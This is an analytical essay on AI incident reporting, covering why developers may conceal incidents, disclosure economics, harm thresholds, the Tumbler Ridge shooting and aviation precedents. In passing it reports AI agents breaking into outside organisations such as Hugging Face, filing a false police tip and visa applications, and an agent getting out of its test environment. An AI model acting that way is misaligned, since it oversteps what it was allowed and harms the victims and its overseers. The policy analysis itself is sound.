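Anthropic's July disclosure is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers keep quiet about incidents. The two victims it had contacted had noticed nothing, and Anthropic published six days after finding the incidents. It could probably have told the victims privately and published nothing. But OpenAI had made a disclosure only nine days earlier, so Anthropic could expect people to ask whether anything similar had happened in its tests.

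OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the Hugging Face incident. By the time it knew that its agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already published an account and gone to law enforcement, and its files contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI still published quickly, within a day, but staying silent would have been risky. In the German wiki case, OpenAI confirmed what outsiders had already made public.

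The October cases fall in between. Anthropic found the false tip itself and told the police, who published the story before the company released its report. The report did not name the government agencies, which Anthropic said was at the request of some of those affected. The public learned about the visa applications from The New York Times and a State Department spokesman, who said that all 20 were incomplete and that the department had not processed them. Whether any law required these disclosures is a separate question. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials have since warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification".

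Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide which details to release. In July an Anthropic spokesperson declined to name the three organisations to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and held back the others to protect the victims. That is a fair reason, and the victims may well prefer it, but a journalist who doesn't know who they are cannot ask them whether Anthropic's version is right.

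### The incidents that are missing

The table includes only incidents that somebody disclosed, so it omits any that a company noticed and kept secret. It is therefore not evidence that developers are slow to notice incidents but fairly open once they do.

The rate of concealment is the share of incidents known to developers that they have withheld. If they have disclosed *D* incidents and withheld *W*, the rate is *W* / (*D* + *W*). The table has five rows, so we can take *D* as 5. The rate is then zero if developers have withheld nothing and 90 percent if they have withheld 45 incidents, but the table would look the same in both cases. Adding more disclosed incidents would not reveal *W*. Someone would have to learn it another way, such as through an inspection, a leak or a court case.

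There is at least a hint that *W* is not zero. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic redacted an incident from one of its risk reports. Claude, which had read the full text, rated the incident as important and publishable in some form. Anthropic may have a good reason for the redaction, and may have described the same incident elsewhere, but readers of the public version cannot tell.

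Incidents that no one has noticed are also missing, though no one has concealed them. After the July disclosure, the office of US Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. They weren't, but Anthropic could not have known that without searching further. The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how hard it looks for them. Every row in the table concerns OpenAI or Anthropic, but this doesn't show that their models misbehave more than others, because a company that never searches its logs will have nothing to disclose.

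The table probably underestimates typical delays, because recent events appear in it only if someone noticed them quickly. An event at the end of September that took 72 days to notice, as the false tip did, would not come to light until December. Public databases also make delays harder to see. The AI Incident Database's *Claude* page dates one of the three break-ins to 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it, so a delay calculated from that entry would be zero days. Anthropic had discovered the break-in six days earlier, and it may date back to April.

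The same problem affects the most encouraging figures in the table, the short gaps between noticing an incident and telling anyone about it. If a company has known about an incident for a year and told nobody, that year does not count towards the average.

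## Why developers have weak reasons to disclose

Outsiders can work out what a developer stands to gain or lose by disclosing an incident, even though they cannot count the incidents that developers have kept secret. A developer that discloses bears most of the losses, while most of the benefits go to other people.

### Who pays and who benefits

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four obstacles for a developer that wants to report safety problems. A report may reveal commercial secrets, damage the developer's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, and if competitors stay silent, the developer takes these risks alone.

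The details that make a report useful also make it risky for the company to write. A candid report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these details could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as anyone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, a lawyer suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in could use its admission that on-call staff saw no need to stop the tests. Regulators may also question a company more closely after it discloses something. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

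Customers may react the same way. A hospital choosing between two models could easily prefer the one whose developer has reported no incidents, even if that developer never checks its logs. As for trade secrets, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

The effect on share prices is probably smaller. Tosun found in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* that returns drop only briefly when a company's first hacking incident becomes public. OpenAI and Anthropic have not had publicly traded shares, although Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026.

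A detailed report could also help attackers, for instance by explaining how an agent got out of its test environment. Unlike a lawsuit, an attack would harm the public as well as the developer. This risk justifies reporting to a regulator in confidence rather than withholding the report entirely.

The benefits of disclosure are spread much more widely. Other developers learn what to look for, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's July disclosure, and possible victims get a chance to prepare. In *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, said that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. A careful developer would therefore gain from industry-wide reporting but can't produce those statistics alone.

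### When disclosure pays

Suppose a developer knows about a dangerous event that nobody else has noticed. Four quantities matter to its decision:

- *C* is the cost of disclosing the event, including lawsuits and lost customers.
- *B* is the benefit to the developer itself, such as goodwill.
- *d* is the chance that the event comes out anyway if the developer conceals it.
- *K* is the extra cost of being caught concealing it, such as a fine or a loss of trust.

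Disclosing has a net cost of *C* − *B*. Concealing costs nothing if the event stays hidden and *C* + *K* if it comes out, which makes the expected cost *d* × (*C* + *K*). A developer that considers only these costs will disclose when

*C* − *B* < *d* × (*C* + *K*)

or, in other words, when *d* is greater than (*C* − *B*) / (*C* + *K*).

Take some invented figures, in millions of dollars: *C* = 50, *B* = 5 and *K* = 50. Disclosure then has a net cost of 45 million, and getting caught costs 100 million. The developer discloses only if it thinks the event has more than a 45 percent chance of coming out. The threshold moves a lot when the figures change:

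| Situation | *C* | *B* | *K* | *d* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 50 | 5 | 50 | 45% |
| No extra cost for concealment | 50 | 5 | 0 | 90% |
| Heavier cost for concealment | 50 | 5 | 200 | 18% |
| More goodwill from disclosure | 50 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| Cheaper lawsuits | 20 | 5 | 50 | 21% |

The inequality leaves out the benefit to everyone else. Even if a warning would save hospitals a billion dollars, the developer's calculation would stay the same.

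The chance of discovery is likely to be low for a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone, because there are no injured people to complain, sue or talk to a journalist. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* rates acute harm with vocal victims as the most likely to reach a public database, and diffuse harm that someone has a reason to hide as among the least likely. A theft of model weights may have no visible victim for months. If the chance of discovery, *d*, is 5 percent, concealment has an expected cost of 5 million dollars, compared with 45 million for disclosure. Disclosure would be less expensive only if the extra cost of being caught exceeded 850 million dollars.

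Still, *d* is not zero. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as from the developers.

### Why silence gives so little away

A well-known argument holds that companies should not be able to gain by keeping quiet, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who withholds information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in work published the same year, showed that buyers will do this under certain conditions.

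Suppose five developers have each completed a safety test, and everyone knows they have the results. The problems they found would cost them 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 million dollars. If all five stay silent, investors assume the average, 20 million. The two developers with the smallest problems can correct that impression by publishing. Investors then assume an average of 30 million for the other three, so the developer with the 20 million problem publishes too. The average for the last two is 35 million, so the developer with the 30 million problem also publishes. The last developer gains nothing from silence, because investors can infer that it has the largest problem. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

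Unravelling depends on disclosure being cheap and believable, and on outsiders knowing that the company has something to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) sets out two theories of why managers might still withhold information. In one, outsiders do not know whether the manager has any. A silent company might then be hiding bad news or have nothing to report, and investors have to treat both cases the same way.

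For example, suppose investors think a developer has a 20 percent chance of having had a serious incident, which could cost anything from zero to 100 million dollars with equal likelihood. Disclosure has no other costs, and nobody else can discover the incident. The developer will disclose incidents up to a cut-off, at which disclosing costs exactly as much as the discount investors apply to a silent company. If *p* is the chance of an incident and *t* is the cut-off as a share of the largest possible loss, this gives

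*t* = (1 − √(1 − *p*²)) / *p*

If investors put the chance of an incident at 20 percent, developers disclose only incidents that would cost them less than about 10 million dollars. A developer with a 60 million dollar incident saves about 50 million by staying silent. If investors put the chance at 80 percent, the cut-off rises to 50 million. Developers disclose every incident only when investors are certain that one has occurred.

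The model predicts that companies will disclose their milder incidents and hide the severe ones. A steady flow of minor disclosures would therefore be poor evidence that a developer isn't hiding severe incidents. Silence is even harder to interpret in AI, because the developer may not have looked for incidents at all.

Suspicion makes disclosure more likely, though. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) argue that when investors learn of bad news independently, managers may reveal what they had been withholding, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. OpenAI's disclosure in July probably made silence less attractive to other developers by raising suspicion about them.

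### The incentive not to look

A developer can't conceal an event it has never found. If a duty to report begins at discovery, a developer that searches its logs may take on an expensive obligation it could have avoided by not searching.

In the example with *C* = 50 and *B* = 5, finding and disclosing an event costs the developer 45 million dollars. If it never looks, it pays 50 million only if the event becomes public some other way, and it avoids the extra cost *K* because it concealed nothing. Leaving aside the cost of the search and the value of fixing the problem, looking costs less on average than not looking only if *d* is above 90 percent, twice the threshold for disclosing an event the developer already knows about.

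Heavier penalties for concealment can strengthen the incentive not to look. With *d* at 20 percent and *K* at 50 million, a developer that finds the event will conceal it, at an expected cost of 20 million. If it had never looked, its expected cost would be 10 million. If *K* rises to 200 million, a developer that finds the event will disclose it, at a cost of 45 million. Ignorance still costs 10 million, so the advantage of not knowing grows from 10 million to 35 million.

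Kolt and colleagues warn that legally requiring developers to disclose safety test results may deter some from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in a law that requires reports only in the context of a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for that assessment, because a company could skip it or do it badly. A developer could also delete its logs sooner or discourage staff from putting suspicions in writing.

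This is a prediction about incentives, not a finding about any particular developer. Developers have good reasons to monitor their systems, including catching intruders and stopping agents from damaging their own networks. In 2026, Anthropic scanned hundreds of millions of transcripts when it could have stopped after a much smaller first review. But a developer less interested in safety would have little reason to do the same unless the law required it to search for incidents as well as report them.

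### How companies have handled news of cyberattacks

The most useful numbers on corporate silence come from cyberattacks, which outsiders often cannot see. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, describes their study of 276 attacks on US public companies between 2010 and 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks before outsiders discovered them or at the same time. They knew about another 47 for at least two days but said nothing until somebody else discovered them. The researchers classed the other 86 as immaterial.

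Share prices fell by an average of 0.72 percent in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56 percent in the month after outsiders exposed one. The researchers conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks, as Dye's model predicts. Part of the larger fall could be investors punishing the concealment, but the researchers report similar results after controlling for this. Direct measures of severity also support their conclusion, though less strongly. Withheld attacks scored 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, compared with 4.32 for disclosed ones. Relative to company value, the companies' own damage estimates were about three times higher for withheld attacks, but only 32 cases had estimates.

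The researchers also used the share prices to estimate how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and Dye's cut-off, the cut-off is twice their average, or 1.44 percent of the company's value. Dividing this by the average loss from a withheld attack, 3.56 percent, gives about 40 percent. Managers therefore seem to disclose once investors think there is about a 40 percent chance that an attack has happened. This figure isn't comparable to the 45 percent in the invented example, which is the chance that a concealed event will come out.

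Companies that withheld attacks had fewer financial analysts following them, about 10 on average compared with 14 for companies that disclosed, which fits the idea that disclosure depends on the chance of getting caught. The evidence on lawsuits is mixed. The researchers think fear of litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Yet high-tech companies, which they treat as having a high risk of litigation, were more likely to disclose, perhaps because concealment would make a later lawsuit worse. *No news is good news*, a theoretical paper on voluntary disclosure, describes a continuing controversy over whether disclosure triggers lawsuits or prevents them.

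Concealment failed in all 47 withheld attacks, so the study can't measure the share of attacks that companies successfully hid. It does show that some companies knew about serious attacks and kept quiet, despite US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guidance to disclose material ones.

A clear legal duty appears to affect managers' behaviour. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on news of cyberattacks that their companies were withholding, but did so less often when state law clearly required the company to report. Because the result concerns trading, it is only indirect evidence that a duty would produce more reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* is more cautious, citing evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

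AI incidents also provide some evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from public databases with the SEC filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 percent, in those filings. Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before or after the event. Companies had failed to disclose the relevant risk for 33 percent of system failures, but for 98 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation, which rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

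The 1.7 percent figure doesn't mean the companies concealed the rest. Most of these incidents were already public, because the databases draw on press coverage. The SEC's rules also require disclosure only of what would matter to a reasonable investor, and a single chatbot failure is unlikely to matter much to Alphabet's investors. The study leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It fits the view that companies disclose risks to themselves more readily than risks to others, but it provides little evidence of how a developer would treat a dangerous event that nobody else knew about.

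Companies have started to warn about more kinds of AI risk, and the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But a company can warn about a risk without acknowledging that it has already materialised. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Meta did this when it added AI agents to its list of risks.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

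Developers do have reasons to disclose, and some apply even when the chance of discovery is low. For example, candour may earn trust. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work that found share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand, though warning investors about a risk is easier than admitting to an incident.

A record of reporting could also help in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told Bloomberg Government that a company that learns from reported incidents and makes improvements has documented evidence of due diligence. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to litigation. Both could be right, because a report helps the company's defence if a repair followed but hurts it if the report shows that staff ignored earlier warnings.

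Employees can make it harder for a developer to conceal an incident. Arnold and Llerena note that many of the public questions about the Hugging Face break-in came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors. When employees might resign or leak, the developer gains more from disclosing, and the incident is more likely to be discovered. But employees can only object to concealment if they know about the incident, and knowledge of the early warnings at OpenAI was scattered across teams.

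Developers also want a say in how governments regulate them, and officials are more likely to listen to a company they trust. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer. A company caught hiding an incident could therefore lose influence while officials are designing a reporting process.

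Developers risk less by sharing information only with competitors than by disclosing it publicly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Each company receives information in return for its own disclosures and avoids publicity. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement, and warnings shared only among developers do not help organizations such as hospitals.

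All these advantages increase *B* or *K* in the model, or reduce *C*. If *B* is larger than *C*, a developer will disclose even when it has no chance of getting caught. In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed, which suggests that *B* can be large for a company that wants a reputation for safety. *B* may be close to zero for a company whose customers care mainly about price. A voluntary system would therefore tend to collect more information from developers that already take incidents seriously than from those that don't.

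## Why neither developers nor outsiders can tell when a harm threshold is crossed

A law could make hiding an incident worse for a developer than disclosing it, but developers can only obey the law if they can tell when they have to report. A harm threshold like the one in California's clause on stolen weights makes this difficult. The developer knows about the theft, but it is the hospital treating the victims that knows about the harm, so neither can tell that the threshold has been crossed.

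A developer that is sure nobody has taken its weights can rule out a duty to report under this clause. But if the weights have been taken, neither the developer nor the hospital can confirm that the duty applies, because that requires knowing about both the theft and the harm and having some evidence that the theft led to the harm. The developer could go years without reporting and not know whether it was breaking the law.

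The law could instead require a report once harm is *likely*. That would help, but each party would still have to estimate the likelihood from only part of the evidence.

### How much the missing half matters

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million account holders, ten of whom are planning a violent attack. The developer's classifier flags 90 percent of the plotters and 0.01 percent of everyone else, which comes to nine plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. Only about 0.9 percent of the flagged users are plotters, so a reviewer who knows nothing else should assume that a flagged user is very probably harmless.

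Suppose the police have some relevant record, such as an earlier call about threats, on half the people who plan attacks and on one in 200 of everyone else. The record is 100 times as common among plotters, so finding one multiplies the odds of a real plot by 100. For a flagged user with such a record, the odds rise from 9:1,000 to 900:1,000, a probability of about 47 percent.

| What someone knows about an account holder | Chance of a real plot |
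|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0001% |
| Police record only | 0.01% |
| Developer's flag only | 0.9% |
| Both | 47% |

The police can't reach 47 percent on their own either, because only five of the about 50,000 account holders they have records on are plotting anything.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often the classifier flags innocent users. If it flagged 0.1 percent of them, the combined figure would fall to about 8 percent. The calculation also assumes that innocent people with a police record are no more likely to be flagged than other innocent people. In practice, the same troubles might lead to both a police record and a flag, and the second sign would then add less information.

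Combining the evidence also has drawbacks. Either the developer gives the police the names of about 1,000 innocent people, or the police give a private company a list of 50,000. If the police acted only when both signs were present, they would miss about half of the plotters the classifier had caught.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers examined them. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

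O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning "based on what we could see at that time." Whether a plan is credible and imminent depends on facts that a chat may not contain, such as whether the person has a gun. This standard isn't strictly a harm threshold, since it doesn't require that anyone has already been harmed.

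The police knew some of those facts. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. They had also removed guns from the home, though the household later got them back, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. It isn't clear how much of this had happened by June 2025.

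Other companies also had some of the information. The shooter had built a game on Roblox, a gaming platform, in which players shot people in a mall. *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026) reports that US authorities arrested and charged a 30-year-old from Washington state in October 2026 in connection with the attack. Prosecutors allege that the suspect talked with the shooter daily on Discord, a messaging platform, and provided advice and money. The suspect has pleaded not guilty.

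As in the worked example, OpenAI lacked information, but that is only part of the explanation. O'Leary's letter also announced that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria, though this was easier to say after eight people had died. If so, the same chats would have led to a referral under the new threshold but not the old one, even if OpenAI had learned nothing about the guns or the police visits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police, the German broadcaster DW reported.

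In its lawsuit against OpenAI, British Columbia alleges that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leaders declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, citing anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The province's allegation is untested. If it is true, OpenAI's staff could judge the danger fairly well from the chats alone, and the company's choice of threshold explains the lack of a report better than detection asymmetry does.

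The shooter had a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police had made the shooter's name public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on chat records and partly on unnamed sources, reports that the shooter moved to it soon after the first account was closed and kept discussing weapons and mass violence until February. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's questions. If the report is accurate, by the winter OpenAI had much stronger evidence than its reviewers had seen in June, but did not know it. The name that led OpenAI to the second account came from outside the company, although British Columbia argues that OpenAI already had the user's name and email address for both accounts.

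Outsiders still can't check OpenAI's judgement against the full record. OpenAI gave the chats to the Canadian police but refused to share them with the province, according to the attorney general (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It is also asking a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province might still get the chats through its lawsuit, but the government that filed it has since lost an election. On 19 November the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm that the case would continue (CityNews, 2026, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*).

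The lack of access to the chats may even have affected how Gomez and colleagues classified the shooting. They excluded it because they did not count ChatGPT among its causes, but an assessor without the chats had no good way to tell whether it was one. Mother Jones has since reported that the chatbot gave the shooter practical help with gun accessories, and British Columbia alleges that it reinforced violent thinking. If either claim holds up, they might have included the case.

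Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police already knew the household and had taken guns from it once.

### Four patterns that make rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame missed incidents on four patterns in reporting rules. One is waiting for confirmed harm, which their conditions for immediate escalation are meant to avoid.

Rules also miss incidents when they assess each event separately. Thousands of users acting independently made the sexualised Grok images, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Gomez and colleagues credit this figure to the research group AI Forensics. One such image can seriously harm the person in it, but it would fall far short of a threshold of several deaths or a billion dollars in damage. A rule that assessed the images one at a time could therefore have missed the whole incident.

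The proposed remedy is to group smaller incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period, then assess the group. The shared cause might be technical, such as the same model or dataset, or it might be similar behaviour in different models or one attacker using several of them. Grouping is fairly easy when one company runs the system, as with Grok, but harder across companies. If a rule requires a report after 100 similar cases in a month and four developers each see 40, nobody reports, although there have been 160 cases. Someone would have to pool the counts, and the companies would have to define a "case" the same way.

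Anyone adding up cases must also decide how to weigh them. A sexualised image of a child is legally different from one of an adult, and a chatbot that encourages a delusion is more dangerous to someone who already has psychosis. Developers already try to predict users' ages and spot signs of mental illness, but do not use these classifications when they rate an incident's severity, according to Gomez and colleagues, who suggest raising the rating when an incident affects vulnerable people.

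Legal wording can also be impossible to test in the time available. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a chatbot's output qualifies, but an engineer handling an incident needs an answer in hours or days. Gomez and colleagues want regulators to agree on measurable proxies beforehand and test them on realistic cases. One proxy might be 500 sexualised images of identifiable people within 24 hours. DORA, the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, already uses numerical criteria. However, a fixed number will miss some harms that nobody foresaw, and a company could try to stay just below it.

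OpenAI's test of "credible and imminent" risk is company policy, not law, but it has a similar weakness. If a dozen people reading the same chats can disagree about whether to call the police, the wording leaves much of the decision to individual judgment.

The May revision of the paper adds a fourth pattern, looking for a separate event when the problem is a *standing condition*, meaning continuing, low-level harm across a large population. The main example is psychological harm among chatbot users, including the hundreds of thousands who, by OpenAI's estimate, show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. A deadline of 15 days after the incident is of little use here, because nobody can say which day the incident happened.

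### Monitoring against a tolerance

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose measuring how common a problem is, establishing its normal level and requiring a report when it rises too far above that level. They borrow the idea of a tolerance from financial regulation, where firms decide in advance how much disruption to an important service is too much.

Suppose a developer checks a random sample of one million users every week for signs of psychosis or mania. Its classifier flags 700 of them on average, or 0.07 percent, and the count has a standard deviation of 35, meaning that it usually stays within about 35 of the average. The developer and its regulator agree that either of these results will require a report:

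- a count above 805 in any week, which is three standard deviations above the baseline;
- counts above 770 for four weeks in a row, which is 10 percent above the baseline.

The developer then updates its model, and the next four counts are 790, 785, 800 and 795. None is above 805, but all four are above 770, so the developer must report at the end of the fourth week. The average rise is about 93 users per million. On a service with 800 million weekly users, that would mean about 74,000 more flagged people a week, though perhaps no single conversation would have looked like an incident.

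The developer can apply this rule without finding out what happened to any of those people, which is its main advantage over a harm threshold. A case that meets the rule doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, or that the update was the cause. Reporting is meant to prompt an investigation, perhaps with data from hospitals.

If the developer changes its classifier, the count may jump when users are no worse off, or fall even though more of them are being harmed. The developer would need to run the old and new classifiers side by side for a while. A baseline that moves with recent data can also hide a slow deterioration. If the rate grew by 1 percent a week, it would be about 68 percent higher after a year, but neither trigger would ever apply, because each week's count would be less than 7 percent above the average of the previous twelve weeks.

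Even a fixed baseline treats the starting level as normal. If 700 cases per million is already unacceptable, a rule triggered only by increases will never require a report of that level. Gomez and colleagues therefore also allow for absolute limits on particular kinds of harm.

Reliable baselines for harm are still far off. Regulators and developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, and developers would then have to measure them continuously. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far published only snapshots. Reliable baselines will require sustained data collection, and probably pooling data across companies. Until then, each developer decides for itself what counts as normal, and nobody can compare these baselines across developers.

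### Can developers estimate the harm instead?

Developers can still judge that harm is likely when they can't confirm it, and OpenAI routinely does so. It referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

But Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure of 200 referrals. They could be most of the serious cases its classifiers found or a small fraction of them, and outsiders don't know how many involved a real plan. OpenAI may not know either, unless the police tell it what they found. A developer that rarely learns what flagged users did will find it harder to improve its estimates of risk. OpenAI plans to publish a first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and an update every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.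 The report would be most useful if it included the number of flags and the outcomes of referrals.

Developers can estimate harm only roughly, and they have little chance to correct their errors. A rule that relied on these estimates would also leave the decision to a company with little reason to report. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, makes a related objection to OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge, arguing that other industries that manage serious public risks don't choose their own reporting thresholds. Banks, for example, must by law flag transactions linked to money laundering.

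### The cost of earlier triggers

Earlier triggers produce more false alarms. If the developer in the worked example had to report every flag, it would send the police 1,009 names to catch nine plotters, or about 111 false alarms for each real plot. This is worthwhile only if catching a plot does more than 111 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Preventing a mass shooting might justify 111 unnecessary phone calls, but 111 unnecessary armed visits to teenagers' bedrooms would be harder to justify. Combining the flags with the police record would reduce the rate to roughly one false alarm per plot.

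OpenAI gave much the same reason for its high threshold. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company avoids over-enforcement out of concern for privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted by The Straits Times, warned against AI companies becoming "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". These objections are reasonable, whether or not OpenAI made the right decision in this case.

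The number of false alarms a trigger produces depends on what the developer has to recognise. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, far more than the two or so police referrals a day. A reviewer can often recognise abuse material from the file itself, but talk of violence is much more ambiguous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* mentions people who are asking about the news, writing fiction or expressing anger.

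It also matters who receives the report, because most of the privacy concerns are about giving a named person's chats to the police. A safety regulator can be told that someone has copied a model's weights, or that signs of psychosis have risen by 13 percent, without being told who any user is. A mistaken report of this kind can still waste people's time, but it won't send an armed officer to someone's home. Tolerances can also keep false alarms rare. If the weekly counts in the earlier example follow a bell curve, chance alone would push one above 805 about once in 14 years. A developer that tracked 20 separate kinds of harm this way would get a false alarm every eight or nine months, which still seems manageable.

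### When to report before harm

Gomez and colleagues limit false alarms by reserving reports made before harm occurs for events that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its effects.

The theft of a powerful model's weights meets all three conditions. The thief can make more copies within hours, nobody can recall them, and the developer can't monitor what the copies do. The Grok images don't qualify, because they were public and counting them would have been enough to tell whether a threshold had been crossed. Psychological harm among chatbot users generally doesn't qualify either. It builds up over months, so a tolerance suits it better.

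It is harder to tell whether the flagged account in Tumbler Ridge met these conditions. The police and OpenAI each had part of the evidence, but in June 2025 it was unclear whether severe harm was likely, and nobody could have known that there were eight months left to intervene. The conditions would be more useful for justifying a rule about certain kinds of event than for deciding what a reviewer should do about one worrying user.

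Public health offers a precedent for such a rule. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype, without waiting to see how many people die. For most other outbreaks, officials first assess how serious and unusual the event is and whether it could spread abroad. Gomez and colleagues note that the rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Similarly, a developer could report a theft of model weights before it knew who stole them or why.

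The comparison with smallpox is limited because a laboratory can test for smallpox, and the disease no longer circulates, so a duty to report every case creates very little work. There is no equivalent test for whether a chatbot has given someone "expert-level" help with a biological weapon, and users ask many innocent questions about biology. Theft of model weights is closer to smallpox because someone either has or hasn't copied the file, though it may take time to find out. Developers would still need to know which models count as dangerous enough, and a regulator could settle that by listing them in advance.

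## Aviation: reporting dangerous events before anyone is hurt

If an airline crew descends too low in cloud, misses a mountain by luck and lands normally, the passengers notice nothing and investigators have no wreckage to examine. Only the crew can report what happened, and they may fear losing their licences if they do. Aviation regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s and now require or encourage reports of many events that hurt nobody.

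### The warning before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to Dulles airport. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974), a controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles from the airport, but gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean he could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. He noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on his chart, but decided it didn't apply to his route. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

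Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). They realised their mistake only when they reviewed the approach after landing. United had started an anonymous reporting programme that January and promised not to punish pilots for what they reported, so the crew told the company. United contacted Dulles tower staff from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It also warned its own pilots that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their altitude, but the warning did not go to other airlines.

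Before Flight 514 crashed, TWA and the US Air Force had both told the FAA that pilots could misread the phrase. FAA witnesses denied knowing about any such confusion, but the NTSB concluded that the evidence did not support them and listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor. A better reporting system might still have saved the flight, because sharing United's warning with other airlines would have let their pilots use it without waiting for the FAA.

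The NTSB also heard from witnesses that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they were afraid of punishment.

### Events that airlines must report

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), known as Part 830, aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of certain events even if nobody gets hurt. These include:

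- a malfunction or failure of the flight controls;
- a fire in flight;
- a complete loss of information from more than half of the cockpit's electronic displays;
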